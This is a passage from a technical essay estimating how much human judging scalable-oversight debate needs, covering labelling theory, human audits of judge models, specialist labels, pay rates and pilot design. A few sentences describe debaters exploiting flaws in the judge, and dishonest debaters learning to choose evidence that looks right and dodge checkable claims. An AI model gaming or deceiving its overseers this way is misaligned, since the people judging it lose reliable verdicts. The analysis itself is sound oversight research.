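√(min(log M, K))

*M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the KL divergence that the developer allows. If *K* is much smaller than log *M*, the developer is wasting labels, and if it is much larger, training changes the model more than the labels can support. In tests with up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter model, the formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results.

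Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log *M*, which raises the achievable improvement by only 41%. Doubling the improvement would take a trillion comparisons. The full theorem also multiplies *M* by the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given question, so if more varied tasks cut this share tenfold, people must label ten times as many comparisons to compensate.

The theorem assumes that the developer chooses the comparisons without knowing anything about which answers are good. Labels on the outputs of an already improved model violate this assumption, so the limit does not apply to them. This is a good reason to spread labelling throughout training instead of buying one large batch of labels at the start.

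People can keep labelling throughout training while the share of episodes they label shrinks. Christiano, Leike and colleagues halved the rate of labelling each time the length of training doubled, so each doubling required about the same number of new labels. If a developer collects 1,000 labels per doubling, going from a thousand episodes to a million takes 10,000 labels, or 333 hours. Going from a million to a billion takes another 10,000 labels, which brings *f* to about 0.002%.

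That schedule may be too sparse for debate. An Atari agent finds flaws in the reward model by accident, but a debater earns its reward by persuading the judge, so it has a direct incentive to find flaws in the judge. The disputed steps on which the judge model and a person disagree are probably the most valuable to label late in training.

### Correcting the average with a human audit

Developers increasingly use models to produce labels. *ScalePRM* (2025) has a model check each step of a solution several times and combines the verdicts into a label, without using human labels or known answers. People may then mainly need to audit the results.

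In *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment* (2026), people reviewed 450 labels that software had assigned to reasoning steps and corrected 46, or about 10%. In *PRO-Step* (2026), researchers checked 50 sequences of steps by hand and agreed with the labelling model 84% of the time. A separate audit with a more advanced model found strong agreement on final answers but agreement barely above chance on intermediate reasoning. Overall agreement can therefore hide poor labels on the steps that are hardest to judge.

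An audit can also correct a judge model's average score. If people judge a random subset of the debates, then

corrected average = judge model's average on all debates + average of (human verdict − model verdict) on the audited debates

Suppose a judge model decides 100,000 debates and accepts the proponent's answer in 82% of them. People judge 450 of these debates, chosen at random, and disagree with the model on 46. In 36 of those, the model accepted an answer that the person rejected, and in the other 10 it rejected an answer that the person accepted. The model's acceptance rate is therefore too high by (36 − 10)/450, or 5.8 percentage points, so the corrected rate is 76.2%.

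The margin of error is about ±2.9 points at 95% confidence. The developer would need 825 human verdicts to get the same precision without the model, which would take 27.5 hours instead of 15. The audit needs fewer verdicts because the model's average over 100,000 debates is already very precise, and the only uncertainty left is how often and in which direction the model disagrees with people.

The auditors should not see the model's verdicts, which might influence their own. They also have to judge a new sample whenever the debaters have changed much, since the judge model may make different mistakes on new arguments. The correction applies only to the average, but training rewards each debate separately, so the debaters still learn from the model's wrong verdicts.

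### Model judges and easier tasks

If a language model could judge debates well without any human labels, *f* would fall almost to zero outside the audits. The evidence is mixed. Carro and colleagues found that weaker AI models did not correct their judgments after a debate as people did, but *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports that debate improves the labels such judges produce. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, which includes debate among its four test games, models oversight skill as rising with general ability only within a middle range. Below that range the overseer can't do the task, and above it more ability doesn't help. A slightly better judge model might therefore help a lot or not at all, depending on its starting ability.

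Another way to reduce labelling work is to have people label easy tasks and rely on the judge model to generalize to hard ones. People can fully review a 64-step analysis in about two hours, so 100 of them take 213 hours, compared with 13,650 hours for 100 analyses of 4,096 steps. But short analyses can't contain some errors that long ones can, such as a conflict between two definitions thousands of steps apart.

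Lightman and colleagues tested their reward model on recent exam questions in calculus, chemistry, physics and competition mathematics. When the model picked one of 100 solutions to each question, its pick was right 72.9% of the time, compared with 61.3% for choosing the most common answer. This shows that step labels can transfer to somewhat different subjects, but not that they transfer to much harder or longer work.

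In the conference talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike (2024) described experiments at OpenAI in which a small model labelled examples for a larger one. The larger model became clearly better than the small one on a range of language tasks, but improved very little at predicting human preferences. Leike took the small improvement on preferences as some evidence that ordinary human feedback will stop working once models are more capable than the people labelling for them, though he noted that people differ from small models.

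He also described a way to get labels with little human work. A person adds a flaw to an existing answer, and the altered answer is almost certainly worse, so nobody has to judge the original. OpenAI trained a model to point out bugs using code altered this way, and the model missed fewer bugs than ChatGPT did. People who used it to judge code were slightly more accurate on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. Planted flaws may also be easier to notice than the ones models produce themselves, so a judge model trained on them could look better than it is.

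### Labels on short pieces of long behaviour

People can also label part of a long episode instead of the whole. Earlier researchers had people compare entire episodes. Christiano, Leike and colleagues had people compare parts of episodes, and gathered about a hundred times as many comparisons with less than ten times as much human labour.

Very short clips were inefficient because raters needed some time just to understand the situation. For longer clips, judging time grew roughly in proportion to length. A long clip was more useful for training the reward model than a short one, but less useful per frame. The researchers therefore tried to use the shortest clips for which raters spent more time judging the behaviour than working out what was happening.

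*A theoretical case-study of Scalable Oversight in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Yan and Lipton, 2024) examines what a system can learn when people can give feedback only on outputs below a certain size. If people give numerical scores, feedback on the small pieces is enough for the average shortfall per episode to shrink towards zero. If they only say which of two outputs is better, the system needs feedback on both the pieces and the higher-level plan that connects them. This is probably because a comparison shows which output is better but not by how much. For example, a person can say that one revenue estimate is better than another without indicating whether the improvement is worth a weaker estimate of costs.

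### Specialists who can only rule answers out

For some questions, no single person knows enough to give the right answer, but a specialist may be able to rule out a wrong one. A cardiologist can say that a patient's illness isn't heart disease without knowing what it is. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to measure an AI system's accuracy from labels that rule out a wrong answer.

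Each question has *K* possible answers, and a different specialist is responsible for each. The developer picks a specialist at random and asks whether that specialist's option is correct. A yes gives an ordinary label, and a no rules out one wrong answer. If *q* is the share of ruled-out cases in which the AI system had avoided the excluded answer, its estimated accuracy is

A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2)

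When a question has four options, a wrong answer has a one in three chance of being the option the specialist excludes. If the system picks the excluded option on 10% of questions, it must be wrong on about 30% of them and right on about 70%. The formula gives the same accuracy, 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 0.7.

These labels contain less information than ordinary ones, so the developer needs 1 + (K − 2)/A times as many to estimate accuracy equally well, where K is the number of options and A is the accuracy. That is about 3.9 times as many for four options and 70% accuracy, and 71 times as many for 16 options and 20% accuracy. In a test on classifying Japanese companies into 16 industries, Yin and colleagues replaced each ordinary label with 15 exclusions, and the estimate was more than twice as uncertain. Combining both kinds of label gave a more precise estimate than either kind alone.

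Yin and colleagues also used the estimates to guide an automated search for better AI systems, which outperformed systems designed by hand on three benchmarks. They generated the exclusions from known answers, so the experiments don't show how often real specialists would wrongly rule something out or how long they would take.

They suggest that the method could also help with debugging, where each engineer can rule out a fault in their own component. For the 4,096-step analysis, suppose eight specialists each know one eighth of the subject matter, and the AI system predicts which part contains the error. A specialist would need about 17 hours to check one part completely. If the system is right 70% of the time, replacing one full label takes about 9.6 exclusions, or 163 hours of work, compared with 137 hours for direct review. The method would not save time here, but it would let people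 supervise an analysis that none of them could review alone.

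## Turning a pilot study into a production estimate

Suppose a developer runs a pilot of 500 debates, and one person judges each of them in 20 minutes. The judging takes about 167 hours. If training then has a million debates and people judge 1% of them, those 10,000 debates would take about 3,330 hours at the pilot's pace.

The production plan differs from the pilot in two ways. Three people judge each debate, because single verdicts turned out to be unreliable, and each judgment takes half an hour, because the questions are harder. With *j* = 1 and the fixed hours left out for now, the cost equation gives

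1,000,000 × 0.01 × 1 × 3 × 0.5 = 15,000 hours

or seven and a half years of one person's full-time work. That is 4.5 times what the pilot's pace suggested, although neither change looks dramatic by itself.

These inputs are illustrative, but they can be compared with studies that used real judges. Half an hour per judgment is between the 11 minutes of the COVID-19 debates and the 109 minutes of a GDPval review. Ten thousand labelled debates is more than the 5,500 comparisons used for each Atari game and fewer than the 33,207 prompts used for InstructGPT's reward model. Three judges per debate is the most optimistic input, because it assumes judges as accurate as those in Khan and colleagues' debates. If the judges were only as accurate as those in the COVID-19 debates, it would take 15 of them for the majority to be right 95% of the time, and the total would rise to 75,000 hours.

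### How far the total can move

Changing one input at a time, with the others at their production values, gives these totals:

| Input | Low value | Total hours | High value | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share labelled, *f* | 0.1% | 1,500 | 10% | 150,000 |
| Repeats, *r* | 1 | 5,000 | 5 | 25,000 |
| Time per judgment, *t* | 5 minutes | 2,500 | 2 hours | 60,000 |
| All three together | | 83 | | 1,000,000 |

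The highest total is 12,000 times the lowest, but both extremes are unlikely because all three inputs would have to be at the same end of their ranges. If each range has a 90% chance of containing the true value, and the inputs vary independently on a logarithmic scale, the total has a 90% chance of being between about 500 and 168,000 hours. The share labelled accounts for 63% of that uncertainty, the time per judgment (*t*) for 30% and the repeats (*r*) for 8%. But harder questions tend to raise *r* and *t* together. If the two always move together, the 90% range widens to 330–253,000 hours.

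Of the three quantities, the pilot measured only *t*, the average judging time. If judging times vary with a standard deviation of 20 minutes, the average over 500 debates is accurate to within about two minutes. But that average is for the pilot's questions, judges and debaters, all of which may change in production. The pilot labelled every debate, which gives no direct information about *f*, and it used one judge per debate, so nobody knows how often a second judge would have disagreed.

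To get a first estimate of *f*, the developer can train a judge model on 100, 200 and 400 of the pilot's labels and test each version on the remaining 100 debates. If the error rate is still falling at 400, more labels will help. A flat error rate is harder to interpret, because Gao and colleagues' reward models were barely better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Budgeting a number of labels is also safer than budgeting a percentage.

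### Disagreement between judges

The cheapest way to learn about *r* is double labelling, in which two people judge the same debate without seeing each other's verdicts. If each is right with probability *a* and their errors are independent, they agree with probability P = a² + (1 − a)², so

a = (1 + √(2P − 1)) / 2

The 71% agreement between GDPval's graders would correspond to an accuracy of 82%, if each comparison had just two possible verdicts.

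A small double-labelled sample leaves a lot of uncertainty about how many judges are needed. Adding a second judge for 100 of the pilot's debates takes 33 more hours. If the two judges agree on 71 of them, individual accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 75% to 89%, and a majority vote could need anywhere from three to eleven judges to be right 95% of the time. Adding a second judge for all 500 debates takes 167 hours and narrows the range to between five and seven judges. The extra labelling is worthwhile when the decision involves 15,000 hours of work.

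Agreement between two people overestimates their accuracy when the same argument misleads both. The pilot therefore also needs some debates with known answers, such as debates about analyses in which the developer has planted an error.

A developer should usually collect single verdicts on more debates rather than several verdicts on each, because a run of a million episodes has plenty of unlabelled debates. Suppose each judge is right 80% of the time. A majority of three is right 90% of the time but takes three judgments. By the earlier rule that the number of labels needed grows with 1/(2a − 1)², 10,000 debates with three verdicts each are about as useful for training as 17,400 debates with one verdict each. The single verdicts take 8,700 hours instead of 15,000. Having a second person judge a random tenth of the single-verdict debates would bring the total to about 9,600 hours and let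 the developer keep tracking how often judges disagree.

Repeats are more valuable where a single wrong verdict matters, such as in a test set or when a person has overruled the judge model. Production budgets should include a higher *r* for those debates.

### Recruitment and instructions

Before anyone judges a debate, the developer has to find suitable people, train them and explain what counts as winning. Rahman and colleagues' screening survey took more hours than all the debates that followed it.

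Commercial data projects have similar overheads. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese-language feature on data workers, follows a writer, under the pseudonym Katya, who found work through Mercor, a company that supplies experts to AI laboratories. An AI interviewed her on camera, and the offer arrived weeks later. To accept it, she had to sign a contract, go through a background check and install monitoring software. Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, a Swedish report on pay in the industry, mentions recurring complaints on Reddit about unpaid tests and interviews that lead nowhere. Those hours belong in *H* because they are human labour, even though they don't appear on the developer's bill.

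Suppose it takes ten hours to select and train one judge. A pilot with ten judges spends 100 hours on this, equal to 60% of the time spent judging. In production, that figure falls to 10% if each judge stays for 100 hours of work, but only to 50% if judges leave after 20 hours, however large the project. Training time per label therefore falls with scale only to the extent that judges stay longer.

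The labour per debate for writing instructions falls much more reliably. If writing the instructions and test questions takes 500 hours, that adds an hour to each debate in the pilot and three minutes to each of the 10,000 in production. Scaling up the pilot's total hours would count this work twenty times.

Rewriting instructions late can add a lot of work because it can make existing labels wrong. Instructions for judging debates have to be detailed enough to cover, for instance, whether a debater loses for a misquotation that doesn't affect the argument. Suppose the developer changes that rule after people have labelled 3,000 debates in production, and the change affects a fifth of them. Judging those 600 debates again, with three people each, takes 900 hours. The same change after the first 100 debates of the pilot would take about seven hours. A pilot should therefore include the strange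 cases early, even though they raise the average time per debate.

### Rejected work, fatigue and overload

Developers also pay for judgments they can't use. Carro and colleagues collected 1.36 responses for each one they kept. At that rate, the production plan would need another 5,400 hours if rejected judgments took as long as the others. A pilot staffed by the researchers' colleagues would probably miss this extra time because it would reject almost no judgments.

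Sometimes a whole batch of work becomes useless. Katya's project stopped two days after she started, and a few days later a supervisor announced that it was over, for reasons not given in the 凤凰网 report. Each task on that project took several hours, and then other workers reviewed the result. Review is easy to leave out of a budget because it isn't called labelling. If a reviewer spends ten minutes on each half-hour judgment, the hours rise by a third.

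Tired judges make it harder to estimate how much labour is needed. Katya's next job began with an online introduction on a Sunday evening, 45 minutes after she signed, and she worked until she had to sleep. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* notes that judging a debate is more demanding than ordinary rating and that people have limited patience and attention. It also suggests that tired or indifferent raters may fall back on choosing the longer answer. Such judges may well finish sooner, which lowers *t* but makes the labels worse and increases the need for repeats. The pilot can test for this by showing the same judge some debates twice, early in one shift and late in another, and by checking whether longer arguments win more often as a shift goes on.

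Code review offers evidence about what happens when a whole team has too much to do. In the company that He and colleagues studied, the number of changes per reviewer doubled as engineers adopted AI tools. The typical reviewer still commented on only about three reviews a month, while approvals without a comment roughly doubled. Most of the extra load went into approvals that left no sign of close reading. The company closed much of the remaining gap with automated AI review, which rose from about 19% of changes to 84%.

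AI-written changes also took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to acceptance, after adjusting for author, month and size. They received about 9% more human comments but went through no more rounds of revision. The 20% is elapsed time, including waiting, so it can't go into the cost equation as 20% more work per judgment. He et al. also treat the 20% difference as a correlation, since AI-written changes may be more complex in ways the study didn't measure.

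The same thing could easily happen to a team of judges, although this evidence comes from only one company. Making 30,000 judgments during a ten-week training run takes about 38 full-time judges. Half as many might still deliver every verdict on time by spending half as long on each debate, and a pilot with no deadline would not reveal this problem.

### Specialists and what they charge

Frontier laboratories spend heavily on human data. *Feeding the machine* says that no good statistics exist on total spending, but gives rough estimates from investors and industry insiders of over $10 billion in 2025, most of it from about five companies.

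Anthropic's accounts set a limit on one company's share. According to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings*, the company had operating expenses of $12.65 billion in 2025, including $7.33 billion for compute and infrastructure. The other $5.3 billion covered human data, salaries, marketing and everything else. An equal split of $10 billion among five companies would be $2 billion each, or more than a third of that remainder. Either Anthropic spent less than the average or the industry estimate is too high. The filing's main cost categories are too broad to show which. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* lists them as the cost of serving customers, research and development, and sales and marketing. Human data presumably falls under research and development.

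Hourly rates are easier to find, though most come from advertisements or from the companies that recruit the experts. Dagens PS cites Mercor's own averages of $111 an hour on its platform and $31 for AI trainers in general. Offers to doctors range from $110 to $250. Al Bayan's *الراتب 1000 دولار في الساعة.. لماذا يخشى أصحاب هذه الوظائف من المستقبل؟* puts Mercor's average at about $105 and general tasks, such as reviewing AI search results, at about $50. It also reports that some advertisements for partners in venture capital firms offer up to $1,000. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters were offering lawyers $400 an hour in October 2026.

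| Judges | Rate per hour | Cost of 15,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| AI trainers, average | $31 | $465,000 |
| General tasks | $50 | $750,000 |
| Mercor's experts, average | $111 | $1.7 million |
| Lawyers, advertised rate | $400 | $6 million |
| Venture capital partners, highest advertised rate | $1,000 | $15 million |

Developers pay more than this, because the recruiting company takes a share. Mercor says it pays experts over $4 million a day, or about $1.5 billion a year, and its annualised gross revenue passed $2 billion in June. If those figures cover the same work, clients pay perhaps a third more than the experts receive. Workers may also get less than the advertised rate. Dagens PS reports that one company promised Swedish-speaking data workers at least €26 an hour, while workers on LinkedIn described pay as low as €3.

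At a third above Mercor's average rate, 15,000 hours cost about $2.2 million, or 0.03% of what Anthropic spent on compute in 2025. Even a million hours would cost less than $150 million. A frontier laboratory can afford most of the range in the sensitivity table for a single training run, but a university group can't. Repeating the exercise for dozens of subjects and model versions would be too expensive even for a frontier laboratory.

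Finding enough qualified people may be harder than paying them. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, says laboratories want three to four times as much expert work as the company can supply. He has an interest in making that work sound scarce because he sells it, but the rates suggest strong demand. Mercor says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. At $4 million a day and $111 an hour, they average only about eight hours each per week. If a field has 50 suitable specialists who each work eight hours a week, 15,000 hours of judging would take about 37 weeks, probably longer than the training run. The developer would have to either use less qualified judges, who take longer or make more mistakes, or split the specialist questions into smaller ones.

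This cost rises with scale. A pilot needs perhaps three specialists and can choose the best available, but production needs more and has to include less skilled ones.

### Debaters and labels that change during training

Pilots usually use debaters that have not yet been trained to win. An untrained model defending a wrong answer may argue weakly or make a mistake that its opponent immediately exposes. After training, a dishonest debater should be better at choosing evidence that looks right and avoiding claims that are easy to check. Judges would then take longer and be less accurate, so both *t* and *r* would rise.

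Honest debaters improve too, and it isn't clear which effect is larger. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes a 2024 experiment by Arnesen and colleagues in which models trained by debating copies of themselves about short stories, with a fine-tuned model as judge. Training raised the judge's accuracy by about 4%. In another experiment from that year, Rein had models debate about code in front of people with no programming experience, and the results after training were mostly negative. Rein's experiment is closer to the situation that matters here, in which people judge specialist work they couldn't do themselves, so a developer should plan for harder judgments after training.

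A pilot can imitate some of this training without running it in full by having each debater write 16 versions of every argument and a judge model pick the one it finds most convincing. Khan and colleagues used this kind of selection in their debates. If people's accuracy falls when both sides use selection, it will probably fall further in production. Selection can't reproduce all the effects of training, which may lead to strategies that none of the 16 versions contains.

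Labels also go out of date as the debaters begin to argue differently. Suppose the developer needs 10,000 current labels throughout training, and each of four updates makes a quarter of them useless. People then have to label 20,000 debates in total, which doubles the judging hours. The pilot can't measure this extra labour because it covers only one version of the model.

Two individual anecdotes from data workers, neither about debate, suggest opposite trends in the labour needed. The Information's *Mercor's Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* reports on an expert who used to think of three or four linguistics tasks a week that OpenAI's o3 model couldn't do, but managed only one or two with GPT-5. His hours per useful task roughly doubled, and the same would happen to judges if the developer wanted labels only on debates that the judge model gets wrong. By contrast,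 Al Bayan recounts that a speech and language consultant told reporters a model learned so quickly from her corrections that it needed her expertise less within a few weeks. For a narrow skill that stays the same, the number of labels needed may fall faster than budgeted.

### A revised budget

Including some of this additional work raises the estimate from 15,000 hours of judging to about 45,000 hours of human work. The assumptions are again illustrative, except for the rejection rate.

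| Item | Assumption | Hours | Hours with ten times as many labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgments kept | 10,000 debates, three judges, half an hour each | 15,000 | 150,000 |
| Rejected judgments | 1.36 judgments for each one kept | 5,400 | 54,000 |
| Expired labels | four updates, each voiding a quarter | 20,400 | 204,000 |
| Selecting and training judges | 10 hours for every 100 worked | 4,100 | 40,800 |
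| Instructions and test questions | 500 hours in total | 500 | 500 |
| Total | | 45,400 | 449,300 |

In this plan, only the instructions take fewer hours per label in production than in the pilot. Instructions and judge training together would have taken 600 hours in the pilot, compared with 167 hours of judging. In production they make up a tenth of the total hours, and expired labels are the largest item.

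Collecting mostly single verdicts on more debates, as described above, would cut the total from 45,400 hours to about 29,000. Halving the share of labels that expire would save about 11,000 hours from the original total, so it is worth checking which old labels the judge model can still learn from before replacing them.

### A pilot that measures growth

With about twice the judging time, the developer could run a pilot that shows how the human labour needed grows. Question difficulty and debater strength are the two factors worth varying, because both will change between the pilot and production and the developer can set both in advance. If the budget allows a third, it should be the judges' expertise, with specialists and laypeople judging some of the same debates.

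1. Prepare analyses of 64, 512 and 4,096 steps. Plant one error in half of them, and have someone check the other half as carefully as the budget allows.
2. At each length, run half the debates with ordinary debaters and half with debaters that submit the most convincing of 16 versions. With 80 debates in each of the six groups, this uses 480 of the 500 debates. The other 20 are for testing the instructions beforehand.
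3. Assign judges at random, two to each debate. If everyone chooses their own debates, the best judges may take the hardest ones and hide the effect of difficulty.
4. Record the active minutes each judge spends on background, on the debate and on the disputed step. Also record the verdict, the judge's confidence and reason, how long they had already worked that day, and the versions of the debaters and the instructions.
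5. Keep a separate account of hours spent on recruitment, training, instructions, quality checks and rejected work.
6. Fit the growth of time and accuracy with length, then write down a prediction for 32,768 steps and test it on about 30 debates.

At 20 minutes per judgment, steps 2 and 3 take 320 hours of judging for the main 480 debates. To estimate the total, the developer should add up the actual minutes for each debate instead of multiplying separate averages.

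#### Fitting the time per judgment

Suppose judgments take 15 minutes on average at 64 steps, 19 at 512 and 26 at 4,096. The overall average is still 20 minutes, as in the original pilot. Three simple formulas fit these results, where *n* is the number of steps and the developer chooses *a* and *b* to match the data:

| Formula | Fitted minutes at 64, 512 and 4,096 steps | Prediction for 32,768 steps | Hours for 30,000 judgments |
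|---|---|---|---|
| t = a + b log₂ n | 14.5, 20.0, 25.5 | 31 minutes | 15,500 |
| t = a × n^b | 14.8, 19.5, 25.7 | 34 minutes | 16,900 |
| t = a + b × n | 16.4, 17.5, 26.2 | 96 minutes | 48,000 |

With 160 debates at each length, random variation can easily move each average by three minutes, so the pilot is too imprecise to distinguish the three formulas, even though one predicts three times as many hours as the others. Testing only two lengths would be even less informative, because every two-parameter formula would fit perfectly.

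The breakdown of minutes can help to choose between the formulas. If the extra time goes into reading longer transcripts, the first formula is reasonable, because halving the dispute takes only three more rounds at each new length. If it goes into learning background, the third may be more accurate. The test at 32,768 steps then gives a direct answer, because an average near 34 minutes per debate is easy to distinguish from one near 96. Thirty debates, with one judge each, take between 17 and 48 hours in total.

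#### Fitting the number of repeats

Accuracy needs its own fit because *r* depends on it. Percentages can't fall in a straight line forever, so odds are better to work with. Suppose judges are right 90%, 85% and 78% of the time at the three lengths. The odds of a correct verdict are then 9 to 1, 5.7 to 1 and 3.5 to 1, falling by a little over a third each time the length rises eightfold. If this continues, the odds at 32,768 steps are 2.2 to 1, or 69% accuracy.

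For a majority vote to be right 95% of the time, it needs three, five and seven judges at the pilot's lengths, and 17 at 32,768 steps. Under the middle formula for time, the judging time for one reliable verdict rises from 3 hours at 4,096 steps to 9.6 hours at 32,768. The fall in accuracy accounts for more of that increase than the longer judgments do. If training used single verdicts instead, the same fall in accuracy would roughly double the number of labels needed.

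The developer should fit separate accuracy curves for the ordinary and the stronger debaters. If the curves move apart as the analyses get longer, training will probably raise the cost most on the questions where debate is supposed to save labour.

#### Signs that the extrapolation is failing

The clearest warning is a result at the fourth length that falls well outside the prediction. If the developer adds that result to the data and fits a new curve, they need another untested length to check the new curve.

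Other warnings appear only in production. If judgments get faster while accuracy on planted errors drops, the judges are probably tired or overloaded, and the time saved will be spent later on repeats. Fewer written reasons would also suggest this, much like the silent approvals in code review. If judges keep agreeing with one another but miss more planted errors, they share a mistake, and a higher *r* won't fix it. If a judge model trained on last month's labels disagrees with people more often on new debates, labels are expiring, and the developer should compare the rate of expiry with the budget.

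Buying the labels in stages also helps. Under the production plan, the first 1,000 labelled debates should take about 1,500 hours of judging. If they take 2,500 hours, the other 9,000 debates will probably take at least 22,500 hours, and the developer can still label fewer debates, choose easier questions or shorten the run.
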